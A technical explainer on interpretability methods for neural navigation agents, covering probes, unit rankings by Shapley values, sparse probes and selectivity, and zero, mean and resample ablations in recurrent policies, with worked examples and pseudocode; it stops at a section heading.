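# Ablating hidden units to test whether a navigation policy uses what a probe finds

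## What a probe shows and what removing units adds

A navigation policy is a trained neural network that steers a robot, usually a simulated one, by turning its sensor readings and memory into a probability for each possible movement. To find out what the network has learned, researchers often begin with a probe, a smaller model trained to predict some fact about the situation, such as the distance to the target, from the policy's internal numbers. If the probe predicts well, those numbers carry the information. Unit ablation is one way to test whether the policy also uses that information to steer. The experimenter picks out internal numbers that the probe uses, replaces them with values that no longer carry the information, leaves the network's weights unchanged, and lets the agent navigate.

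Most unit-by-unit experiments on navigation agents date from 2018 to 2022 and used small recurrent networks. Today's agents are often much larger. *LightNav-0* (2026), for instance, starts from a general vision-language model. The logic of the test is still easiest to see in the small agents, because their entire memory is a few hundred numbers that an experimenter can overwrite one at a time.

### The agent and its tasks

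Take a simulated robot in an unfamiliar flat. At every time step its camera image passes through an encoder, a network that compresses the picture into a short list of numbers. A second list describes the goal, which may be a reading from a position sensor or the name of an object. Both lists feed a recurrent layer of 512 hidden units. Each unit is a single number, and the layer computes its new 512 values from the incoming lists and from its own 512 values one step earlier. Together these values form the hidden state, the agent's only memory. A linear layer then converts the hidden state into action probabilities:

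$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad \pi(a \mid h_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)_a$$

Here $x_t$ is the encoded input at step $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. GRU stands for "gated recurrent unit", but it refers to the whole layer of 512 units.

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, ran ablations on agents built this way. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained a similar agent with a different recurrent design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), and four actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left by 10 degrees, turn right by 10 degrees, and stop. Each hidden unit directly affects the choice of action through four weights, one for each action. It also affects later actions indirectly, because its value at one step helps to set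 the whole hidden state at the next.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) gave their agents no camera, only a sense of their own movement. The agents still reached the target in 95.1% of episodes in buildings new to them, but almost never did so without memory.

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard form of two tasks that recur in this research. In PointNav the agent must reach a given coordinate, and in ObjectNav it must find any instance of a named kind of object, such as a chair. An episode succeeds only if the agent signals that it has finished, since wandering past the target does not show that the agent can recognise its arrival. The PointNav agents in *DD-PPO* had to stop within 0.2 metres of the coordinate. For ObjectNav, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra,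 Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the agent should stop within about a metre of the object, at a spot from which the camera can see it.

The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. SPL, short for "success weighted by path length", also takes account of detours:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} \ell_i / \max(\ell_i, p_i) & \text{if episode } i \text{ succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

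Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $s_i$ is the score of episode $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the agent's path. Suppose the agent runs two episodes. In the first, the shortest path is 8 metres, and the agent walks 10 metres and stops at the target, which scores 8/10 = 0.8. In the second, it follows the 6-metre shortest path but stops half a metre short, which scores 0. The success rate is 0.5 and the SPL is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. If an ablation makes the agent walk 16 metres in the first episode, the success rate stays at 0.5 but SPL falls to (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, so the success rate alone would not show the damage.

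SPL also has limitations. Batra and colleagues point out that it doesn't penalize turning in place and gives a near miss the same score as never setting off. *StopWatch* (2026) explains that even a sensible search in ObjectNav will usually score below 1, because the shortest path assumes the goal's location is already known. The two measures are still standard, and *SpikingNav* (2026) reports them for both tasks.

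### What a probe measures

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a model $g$ that maps an internal representation to some property. For a navigation agent, the representation is the hidden state $h_t$, and the property, here called a concept, can be anything the simulator reports, such as the distance to the target or whether the way ahead is free. The experimenter records hidden states as the agent moves, pairs each with the true value of the concept, trains the probe on these pairs, and tests it on episodes not used for training. The agent's weights stay frozen throughout.

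The blind agents have no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory detected whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the memory contains this information, but it doesn't show whether the agents use it to turn away from walls.

Probe accuracy measures a statistical association between hidden state and concept. It cannot measure what the agent acts on, because the probe and the agent are trained separately. As Belinkov notes, the task that the original model was trained for plays no part in training the probe. If one removed the agent's action layer and replayed the recorded hidden states, the probe accuracy would be exactly the same, even though the agent could no longer act.

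Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find information that a model doesn't need for its task. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered tense 82.8% of the time from one such model, and 82.9% of the time from the same kind of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

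### Three ways to be decodable and unused

The simplest reason a probe can find information that the policy doesn't use is that the network copies its input. In PointNav, a sensor supplies the target's distance at every step, and a recurrent layer passes on much of what it receives even without training. Dwivedi and colleagues could read target distance even from untrained agents. Something similar explains much of the tense result, since probe accuracy for tense fell sharply when Ravichander and colleagues replaced the pretrained word vectors at the input with random ones. An agent may well use an input that it copies, but a probe could decode that input equally well if the agent didn't use it.

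A probe can also predict a quantity from something correlated with it, which is harder to spot. On a fairly direct walk, the distance from the start grows as the distance to the target shrinks. If the hidden state held only the distance to the target, a probe could still predict the distance from the start quite well, and a researcher might conclude that the agent tracks how far it has come. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a controlled experiment in which the representations contained only a feature correlated with the concept, not the concept itself. Probes still predicted the concept better than chance, and they did better as the correlation grew stronger.

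Finally, the variable may be a by-product that the network computes but does not use for its output. An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has to output their sum. Its three hidden units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden units are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe reads $i+j$ from the first unit without error, yet setting that unit to zero leaves the output at 9, while setting the middle unit to zero reduces it to 0.

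In a recurrent agent, a unit with zero weights into the action layer can still influence later steps through the memory. It counts as idle in this sense only if neither route affects the agent's actions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing as a typical case. In navigation, the memory of a doorway that the agent has already passed may linger for a while after it has stopped mattering.

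*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a recurrent network that solves grid mazes. A probe could tell from the network's internal state, with accuracy above 90%, whether its answer formed a valid path. Yet removing the directions that the probes had found did about as much harm as removing random ones. The network plans on a full map and does not move through rooms, so the result does not carry over directly to an agent with a camera. It is still a good reason to test whether a network uses the information a probe can decode, rather than assume that it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly treats any description of what a component does as a hypothesis until it is validated.

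### Comparing episodes with and without the units

Suppose that one hidden unit is high whenever the agent is close to the target, and that the agent usually stops when the unit is high. Recordings alone cannot show whether the unit triggers the stop or the position sensor drives both the unit and the stop by separate routes. Forcing the unit to a different value while the sensor keeps working can show this. Stopping will change if it depends only on the unit, and will continue as before if the sensor drives it by another route.

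For a whole episode, the natural quantity to compare is the expected return, the total reward that the agent collects on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\tau$ stands for one complete run of observations, actions and rewards, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less (it was 0.99 in *DD-PPO*). Let $S$ be the set of chosen units and $\tilde h_{S,t}$ the replacement values. The effect of the ablation is then

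$$\Delta_S = J(\pi) - J\big(\pi;\ \mathrm{do}(h_{S,t} := \tilde h_{S,t}\ \text{for all } t)\big)$$

The "do" comes from causal inference and marks a value that the experimenter imposes, as opposed to one that happened to occur. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the same notation to compare a model's output with and without an intervention. Navigation complicates this comparison because the second expectation runs over the episodes that the damaged agent produces. One wrong turn changes the camera images the agent receives, and therefore its hidden states, and the agent can compound small errors or recover from them.

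The reward is closely related to the reported measures. *DD-PPO* gave its agent a reward of 2.5 times the episode's SPL at the end, plus a small amount for each step that brought it closer to the goal and a penalty of 0.01 for every step. Without the per-step terms, the discount and the factor of 2.5, $J$ is the expected SPL and $\Delta_S$ is the fall in SPL.

A positive $\Delta_S$ supports a claim of necessity. Activity is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour. Testing sufficiency requires a different experiment. One could record certain units at the moment of a successful stop and copy their values into an agent that is still five metres from its target. If that agent stops, the activity was sufficient for stopping, but it may not be necessary, since other units might also trigger a stop.

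Redundancy also limits what an ablation can show. If two groups of units each hold the target's distance and the policy reads both, removing only one may do little, even though the policy uses both. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested. Contexts matter a great deal for a navigation agent, because units that register obstacles will look dispensable if the agent is tested only in an empty room.

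### Four claims that are easy to run together

A sentence such as "the agent uses these units to track the target" packs several claims into one. Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example for target distance | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe recovers the distance from the 512 units | Probe accuracy on new episodes, compared with an untrained agent |
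| These units carry it | Ten particular units are enough to recover it | A probe that reads only those ten |
| The policy needs these units | Navigation gets worse without their activity | Ablation, compared with an equally large control set |
| The policy needs them because of this information | Navigation gets worse because the distance is gone | An ablation that removes the distance and spares whatever else the ten units carry |

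A probe can find information in units that the network doesn't need, and this happens often enough to matter. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) grouped the units of four image-recognition networks and compared how well a probe could identify a class of image from each group with how much removing the group hurt recognition of that class. The two rankings only partly overlapped. The probe could identify a class very well from units that responded much less to it than to other images, but removing those units had no effect. Most of the damage came from removing units that were both selective for the class and strongly active in general. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also found that ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output far more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to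 the probe.

A fall in SPL does not establish the last claim in the table, which is the one researchers usually care about. Ten units that carry the target's distance may also carry its direction, or help keep the whole memory stable from step to step. Removing them would then harm navigation for reasons unrelated to distance. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in interpretability research, lists three assumptions behind the inference from probe to behaviour. They are that the concept sits in a few units or a small subspace, that the ablation removes all of it, and that the change in behaviour reflects its loss. If other units still hold the distance, a small effect is weak evidence about whether the policy depends on it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes this failure for ablations that remove a single direction from a layer. The remaining dimensions still held the quantity, so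 the ablation measured the effect of damaging one format of the information and did not test whether the information itself was needed.

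## Probing the hidden state and choosing which units to remove

Experimenters usually use a probe to choose which hidden units to ablate. The quality of that choice is limited by the recordings used to train the probe and by the rule used to rank units from the trained probe.

### Recording and splitting the data

The experimenter must pair each recorded hidden state with the concept's true value at the same moment. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained maze agents that see a cue and must later turn to the side it indicates. A probe on the agent's memory scored 0.52 for a new cue, about as good as guessing, and 0.99 after the agent had written to its memory once. An experimenter who paired each cue with the memory from one step too early would have concluded that the agent does not store the cue.

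A well-trained agent rarely bumps into furniture or revisits a place, so recordings of its own episodes contain few examples of either. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore had a person drive through the rooms, exploring them fully and colliding on purpose. They then forced every agent along these routes, so that each network updated its hidden state at every step but its own choice of action had no effect. Using the same routes for every agent also made the agents easy to compare.

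Training and test data should come from different episodes, and preferably from different buildings. Consecutive hidden states are often nearly identical because the agent has barely moved. If the experimenter split the steps at random, almost every test state would closely match one in the training data, and a flexible probe could score well by memorizing. Splitting by episode prevents this, and splitting by building also stops the probe from exploiting facts about one flat, such as that a certain view of the sofa always means the target is two metres away. Dwivedi and colleagues used separate rooms for training and testing.

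*MotionMEM* (2026), which probes a robot policy, takes two more precautions. It rescales the hidden values using averages from the training episodes only, so that no information about the test episodes leaks into the probe. It also gives every episode the same total weight, so that one long episode of a robot stuck in a corner can't dominate the score.

### Training the probe and checking its score

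The simplest probe is linear and predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the hidden units. Dwivedi and colleagues used boosted decision trees instead. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether unit 10 is above 0.3. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the remaining errors. Trees can capture combinations of units that a weighted sum would miss.

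Raw accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the way ahead is free at 80% of steps. A probe that always predicts "free" is right 80% of the time without reading the hidden state at all. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for this with a score called recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority share}}{1 - \text{majority share}}$$

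If the trivial answer is right 80% of the time, a probe with 90% accuracy has a recovery of (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, halfway between the trivial answer and a perfect one.

To check whether the information comes from training or is copied from the input, the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Both networks should follow the same path, because an untrained agent choosing its own actions would record quite different situations.

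Wijmans and colleagues compared their trained blind agent with an untrained one that they moved along the same route. They trained a decoder to predict a floor plan from each agent's final memory and measured how much the predicted plan overlapped the true one. The overlap was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for the untrained one, so learning to navigate clearly added information about the layout. For agents with a depth camera, the untrained network had slightly more overlap than the trained one (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network had higher accuracy averaged over free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). Without the untrained comparison, the trained depth agent's 40.1% overlap would have looked like better evidence of a learned map than the blind agent's 32.5%.

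An "untrained" baseline may also be only partly untrained. Dwivedi and colleagues used one baseline with random weights throughout and another with random weights only in its recurrent layer, which kept an image encoder trained on ordinary photographs. If a probe does well on the baseline with the trained encoder and badly on the fully random one, the encoder probably supplies the information, and navigation training did not have to create it.

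A separate check for memorization is to retrain the probe with random labels in place of the true ones. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, subtract the probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. A small difference means that the probe could have learned almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

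### Ranking units with Shapley values

Once the probe works, the experimenter needs to know which units it relies on. Dwivedi and colleagues used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which is based on a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the hidden units, and the winnings are the probe's prediction at one time step.

The calculation starts from the prediction one would expect without knowing any unit's value. It then reveals the units one at a time, in some order, and notes how far the prediction moves when unit $i$ has its turn. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is the average of this movement over all possible orders:

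$$\phi_i(f,x) = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\Big[f_x\big(P_i^R \cup \{i\}\big) - f_x\big(P_i^R\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the probe, $x$ is the hidden state at one step, and $M$ is the number of units, which can be put in $M!$ orders $R$. The set $P_i^R$ contains the units that come before unit $i$ in order $R$, and $f_x(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the units in $S$ are known.

A probe might predict the distance to the target from two units, A and B. The expected prediction is 5 metres if neither unit's value is known, 3 metres if only A's is known, 4 metres if only B's is known, and 1 metre if both are known.

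| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 − 5 = −2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| B, then A | 1 − 4 = −3 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Average | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The two Shapley values add up to −4, the change from 5 metres to 1 metre. A accounts for more of that change because it moves the prediction further in both positions.

The number of possible orders for 512 units has more than a thousand digits, so nobody can go through them all. A fast algorithm computes exact Shapley values for decision trees, which is one reason Dwivedi and colleagues chose trees as their probe. To get a single ranking, they averaged the absolute Shapley value of each unit over all test steps. Without absolute values, a unit that raises the prediction by 2 metres half the time and lowers it by 2 metres the other half would average zero, even though the probe depends on it heavily.

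### Ranking units with a sparse linear probe

A linear probe comes with a ranking built in, since each unit has a weight. To concentrate the weight on a few units, the experimenter can add a penalty on the size of the weights, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_t \mathrm{loss}\big(w \cdot h_t + b,\ y_t\big) + \lambda \sum_{i} |w_i|$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $y_t$ is the true value of the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights. As $\lambda$ grows, weights that improve the probe's predictions only a little become zero.

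Wijmans and colleagues used this method to find which values in their blind agents' memory best reveal collisions. The memory contains 3,072 values, two for each of the 512 units in each of three LSTM layers. They trained the probe on a million steps after rescaling every value to the same average size. Without rescaling, a value that is usually large could strongly affect the probe's output through a small weight, and so look unimportant. They tried penalties from 0 to 1,000 and looked for one that left few important values without much loss of accuracy. The ten values with the largest weights were enough to detect collisions with 96% accuracy, compared with 98% for all 3,072.

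The result shows only that these ten units are enough for the probe to detect collisions. Wijmans and colleagues did not ablate them to test whether the agent uses them. The penalty favors leaving out any unit that repeats what another has already supplied, so the remaining 3,062 units may contain the same information, and the policy may read it from there. A sparse probe can therefore find a small set of units sufficient for decoding, but it is poorly suited to finding every unit that an ablation would have to remove.

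When the researchers plotted the values of the ten units, the points fell into four clusters: one for collisions, one for forward moves without a collision, and two for turns. Removing the units would therefore remove information about the agent's last action as well as about collisions.

### Ranking units by selectivity

An experimenter can also rank units without a probe, by comparing each unit's average activity when the concept is present with its average when the concept is absent. If a unit averages 0.6 while the target is in view and −0.1 otherwise, its selectivity for target visibility is the difference, 0.7.

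To compare probing with ablation, Hayne and colleagues measured how every unit in the image classifier AlexNet responded to 2,500 images from 50 classes. They then divided each layer's units into 16 groups of equal size, according to how selective the units were for a given class and how active they were on average. They removed a group by setting its activity to zero, and measured the damage by counting how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

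Selectivity alone predicted the damage poorly, because most of the damage came from removing units that were both selective and highly active. Removing the most selective and most active group from one layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, whereas "junco", a small bird, never fell by more than 60 in any layer. The pattern was less clear in two of the other three networks, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where removing several other groups also caused damage.

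These networks classify single images and have no memory, so the result may not carry over to a recurrent agent. The result also depends partly on the ablation method, because setting a unit to zero changes almost nothing if its activity was already close to zero. Even so, each unit's average activity is worth recording alongside its selectivity, since this takes no extra work.

Antverg and Belinkov found more encouraging results for a selectivity ranking in language models. They compared it with two probe-based rankings for features such as tense and grammatical gender. When they shifted the top units towards their typical values for a different label, such as past instead of present tense, the selectivity ranking usually changed the intended feature more often and with fewer units. It did so despite usually being the weaker ranking by probe accuracy. But when they set the units to zero,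 no ranking was clearly better, so the selectivity ranking's advantage may not extend to ablation.

### Why a high rank may not matter to the policy

All three methods rank units by their relation to the concept, without using the weights that the policy applies to hidden units to produce actions. Dwivedi and colleagues note that SHAP "does not imply causality", which is why they then ablated units.

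Correlated units cause the most obvious problem. Suppose units A and B always have the same value, and either one alone moves the prediction from 5 metres to 1. Whichever comes first in the order gets −4 and the other gets 0, so each averages −2. With four identical units, each would average only −1. A different unit worth −1.5 would then rank above all four, even though together they account for −4. If the trees use only one of the four, the standard algorithm gives that unit all the credit and the other three none. Removing only the top-ranked unit would then leave three exact copies in place.

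A unit can rank highly even if it carries almost no information. In one PointNav agent, the top-ranked unit for distance from the start barely changed during navigation (its variance was $4.9 \times 10^{-9}$). Dwivedi and colleagues suspect that the trees combined it with units that encode the distance to the target. Replacing such a unit with its average would barely change the agent's behaviour.

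A nonlinear probe may also compute something that the policy never does. Suppose one unit holds how far ahead the target is and another holds how far it is to the side. Boosted trees can combine the two into a straight-line distance and will rank both units highly for it, but the policy might only compare them to decide whether to turn. A large performance gap between the trees and a linear probe suggests that the trees are doing part of the computation. In language models, *Refit the Probe* found that a small neural network improved on the linear probe by at most about 0.75 percentage points, so the linear probe had missed very little.

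Antverg and Belinkov show that retraining the probe on the top ten units alone is a poor way to validate a ranking, because the result also depends on the quality of the probe. In some of their tests, one type of probe did better with a random ranking, or even with its own ranking reversed, than another type did with its own best units. A fairer comparison keeps the probe fixed and changes only the ranking.

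The recordings also affect which units are chosen. If a person collides with furniture on purpose, units that register collisions will stand out in the data. An agent that almost never collides may hardly use those units, so ablating them during its own episodes would show little effect. Allchin addresses a related problem in recurrent agents that steer an abstract machine with hidden states. The results of a probe trained on an agent's own play depend on both what the network represents and which states the agent tends to visit, so Allchin also trains a probe on random play and reports both. A similar test for navigation would rank the units once on human-driven routes and once on the agent's own, then check whether the same units rank highest.

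### When the code shifts

The hidden state can also represent the same fact differently depending on which controller is steering. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using a simulated drone that must reach a destination while avoiding other aircraft. Its policy has a recurrent layer of 64 LSTM units. At times another controller takes over for a second or two. The policy's memory keeps updating during the interruption, but from observations that result from the other controller's actions.

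They trained linear probes on 250 uninterrupted flights and tested them on 250 others. After scaling each variable to a standard deviation of 1, they scored the probes with

$$D = 1 - \mathrm{RMSE}^2$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The drone's own position scored between 0.80 and 0.86, the distance to the nearest other aircraft 0.72, and the policy's next action 0.91. The high score for the next action is no surprise, since the policy chooses its action from the same hidden state.

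If such a probe does worse after an interruption, the memory may have lost the information or may hold it in a different form. Suppose, for example, that a unit normally equals the target's distance in metres divided by 10, and the probe multiplies it by 10. After an interruption, the unit is always 0.3 too high, so every prediction is 3 metres too large. If distances have a standard deviation of 3 metres, the scaled error is 1 and $D$ falls to 0. But the unit still determines the distance exactly, and a probe retrained on the new states would have $D = 1$.

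Conrad and colleagues accounted in two ways for the possibility that an interruption changes how the hidden state encodes variables. They subtracted an estimate of the extra error from applying the old probe to shifted states, and they also fitted separate probes to the interrupted and uninterrupted flights. Most variables were still harder to decode after an interruption, so a change in encoding does not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Conrad and colleagues add that the information need not be permanently lost, since a nonlinear probe might still find it.

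When a person drives a navigation agent, they interrupt the agent's own control for the whole episode. If units are ranked for ablation using those recordings, the ranking may reflect a code that the agent doesn't use when it steers itself. Testing the probe on the agent's own episodes will reveal this problem, and refitting it on those episodes will show whether the information is still present and in which units.

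### What to decide before ablating

Each of these steps leaves the experimenter with choices, and anyone who makes them after seeing the ablation results can find an effect almost anywhere. With four concepts, three ranking methods and five set sizes, there are 60 possible ablations. If none of the units mattered and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about three would still look significant. It is therefore best to write the plan down first:

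| Choice | Plan for target distance | Plan for whether the way ahead is free |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Distance to the target in metres | Whether the agent can move forward one step |
| Ranking rule | Mean absolute Shapley value on held-out scenes | The same |
| Set sizes | 5, 10, 20 and 50 of 512 units | The same |
| Predicted change | The agent stops in the wrong place or not at all, so success falls | The agent collides more and takes longer routes, so SPL falls |

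The sets of units to remove should vary widely in size. Antverg and Belinkov could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 units in a layer of a language model without changing its output, but after they zeroed 600 or 700, the model produced mostly meaningless punctuation. Testing only one small set might therefore miss a real dependence, and removing a very large set would break the network whatever the units encode.

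The predictions should differ between concepts. If removing the target-distance units makes the agent stop in the wrong place but not collide more, the result fits the prediction for target distance. If the agent does both, general damage to its memory is at least as likely an explanation.

Allchin used such a plan to investigate why some agents had failed to learn the hidden state of their task. The plan listed two possible causes, a weak training algorithm and a reward that came only at the end, along with the result that would support each. The experiment mainly supported the first cause, so Allchin had to give up the stronger claim that agents cannot learn the state from such a sparse reward.

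## Setting units to zero, to their average or to values from another episode

The rest of the network takes a number from each of the 512 units at every step, so the experimenter can't leave the chosen units out and must replace their values. The usual replacements are zero, the unit's average, and a value the unit had in another episode.

To see what each one removes, split the activity of unit $i$ at step $t$ into its average over many recorded steps, $\mu_i$, and its departure from that average, $\delta_{i,t}$:

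$$h_{i,t} = \mu_i + \delta_{i,t}$$

| Method | Replacement $\tilde h_{i,t}$ | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | The average and the variation | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | $\mu_i$ | The variation | The unit's constant contribution |
| Resample ablation | $h'_{i,s}$, from step $s$ of another episode | The link between the unit and the current situation | The unit's average and normal range |

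The mean $\mu_i$ is the same whether the target is near or far, so only the variation around it can carry information about the situation. Mean ablation removes only this variation. Zero ablation also removes the mean, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network.

Resampling removes all information about the current situation only if the experimenter picks the other moment at random. If they copy values from the matching step of another episode, the replacement still reflects how long the agent has been walking, and so roughly how far it has left to go.

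### Choosing the other episode

Choosing the other episode deliberately can help show which information matters. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that steers through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The researchers found 11 channels (grids of units) that track the cheese, and replaced their values with values from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's preferred action at a fork in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. Both tests gave the same units natural values, so the difference is good evidence that the policy uses these channels for the location of the cheese. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information. This network has no memory, but in a recurrent agent the two episodes should also match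 in what the agent has done so far.

The main weakness of resampling is that it can combine values that never occur together. Suppose two units hold the sine and cosine of the target's direction, so their squares always add up to 1. They are (0, 1) when the target is straight ahead and (1, 0) when it is directly to the right. Replacing only the sine in the straight-ahead state with its value from the other state gives (1, 1), which matches no direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single units between natural states will eventually produce such a combination, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the units. Copying all the targeted units from one moment keeps them consistent with each other, but they can still conflict with the units that weren't copied.

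### A constant unit that looks vital

Suppose that a unit averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the agent is choosing between turning left and turning right. The unit adds twice its value to the logit difference, which is the score for left minus the score for right. At its average it adds 1.6, and the other units subtract 1.6, so the choice is even:

$$p(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2h_i - 1.6)}}$$

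Setting the unit to zero makes the logit difference −1.6. The probability of turning left falls to 17%, against 83% for turning right, and the agent now strongly favors turning right wherever it is. Setting the unit to its mean changes almost nothing. Even at a step where the unit was 0.85, one standard deviation above average, the probability of turning left only falls from 52.5% to 50%.

If the small variation is noise, the unit carries no information about the target or anything else and works like a fixed bias in the action layer. The network needs that bias, so zeroing the unit may ruin navigation even though the policy has lost no information. The effect of zeroing the nearly constant unit that ranked first for distance from the start could easily be misread as a loss of information. Dwivedi and colleagues avoided this mistake by using mean ablation. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning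 Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) gives the same reason for holding the memory of robot-arm agents at its average.

Setting units to their mean can do more damage than setting them to zero, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found for image-recognition networks in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Those networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Zero is probably a common output for such a unit, whereas fixing it at its mean would indicate a faint trace of some feature in every image.

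A mean can also be a value the unit never takes. If a unit is −1 when the target is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, its mean may be close to 0. Plotting each unit's values before the ablation will reveal such cases.

### Where to intervene in the recurrent layer

In a recurrent agent, the experimenter also has to decide which copy of the unit's value to replace. One common version of the GRU updates its memory as follows:

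$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
n_t &= \tanh\big(W_n x_t + U_n (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_n\big) \\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot n_t
\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists unit by unit. The layer computes candidate values $n_t$ from the new input and the old state, and $r_t$ controls how much of the old state is used. The gate $z_t$ then controls how far each unit moves towards its candidate. If $z_t$ is 0.1 for a unit, its new value is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the candidate.

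The experimenter can replace a unit's value where $h_t$ feeds into the action layer, where it feeds into the next step, or in both places.

| Place | Action layer reads | Next step receives | What a drop in performance suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action copy | Replacement | Original | The policy uses the value directly to choose the current action |
| Carried state | Original | Replacement | Later updates need the remembered value |
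| Both | Replacement | Replacement | The policy needs the value by at least one route |

In PointNav, a unit may hold the target's distance and update it from the position sensor at every step. Replacing the value carried to the next step would then do little, because the sensor soon restores it, but replacing the copy sent to the action layer could make the agent stop in the wrong place. Another unit may record that the agent has already searched the kitchen. If that unit has no weight in the action layer, replacing the copy sent there does nothing. Replacing the carried value could still send the agent back into the kitchen, because other units would no longer receive the record when the kitchen door comes into view.

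Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, intervened on the carried state of a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They set the previous value of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute those channels from the current observation and the remaining channels. This removes only the information that the chosen channels carried over from earlier steps. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6% when they zeroed the 59 channels that store planned moves, and by 10.5% when they zeroed the other 37. Zeroing a random 37 of the planning channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the larger number of planning channels does not fully explain the difference.

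An LSTM, the design used in the blind agents, carries two values per unit, a cell state and a hidden state, so an experimenter must also decide whether to replace one or both. In the Sokoban agent, which also has LSTM layers, holding the cell states at their average reduced the share of puzzles solved by 21%, while doing the same to the hidden states left the agent unable to solve any. If an experimenter replaces only a unit's hidden value, the cell value remains and can help restore the hidden value at the next step.

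This pseudocode for a GRU agent covers all three places:

```
h = zeros(512)
obs = start_episode()
for t in 1, 2, ..., 500:
    x = encode(obs, goal)
    h = gru(x, h)
    changed = copy(h)
    if t in ablation_steps:
        changed[S] = replacement(t)   # zero, mean, resampled or fitted
    action_copy = changed if place is "action" or "both" else h
    carried     = changed if place is "memory" or "both" else h
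    action = sample(softmax(W @ action_copy + b))
    obs, done = take_step(action)
    if done: stop
    h = carried
```

Even if the experimenter changes only the action copy, the memory will soon differ from the memory in the undamaged episode, because a different action changes what the agent sees next.

### One step or the whole episode

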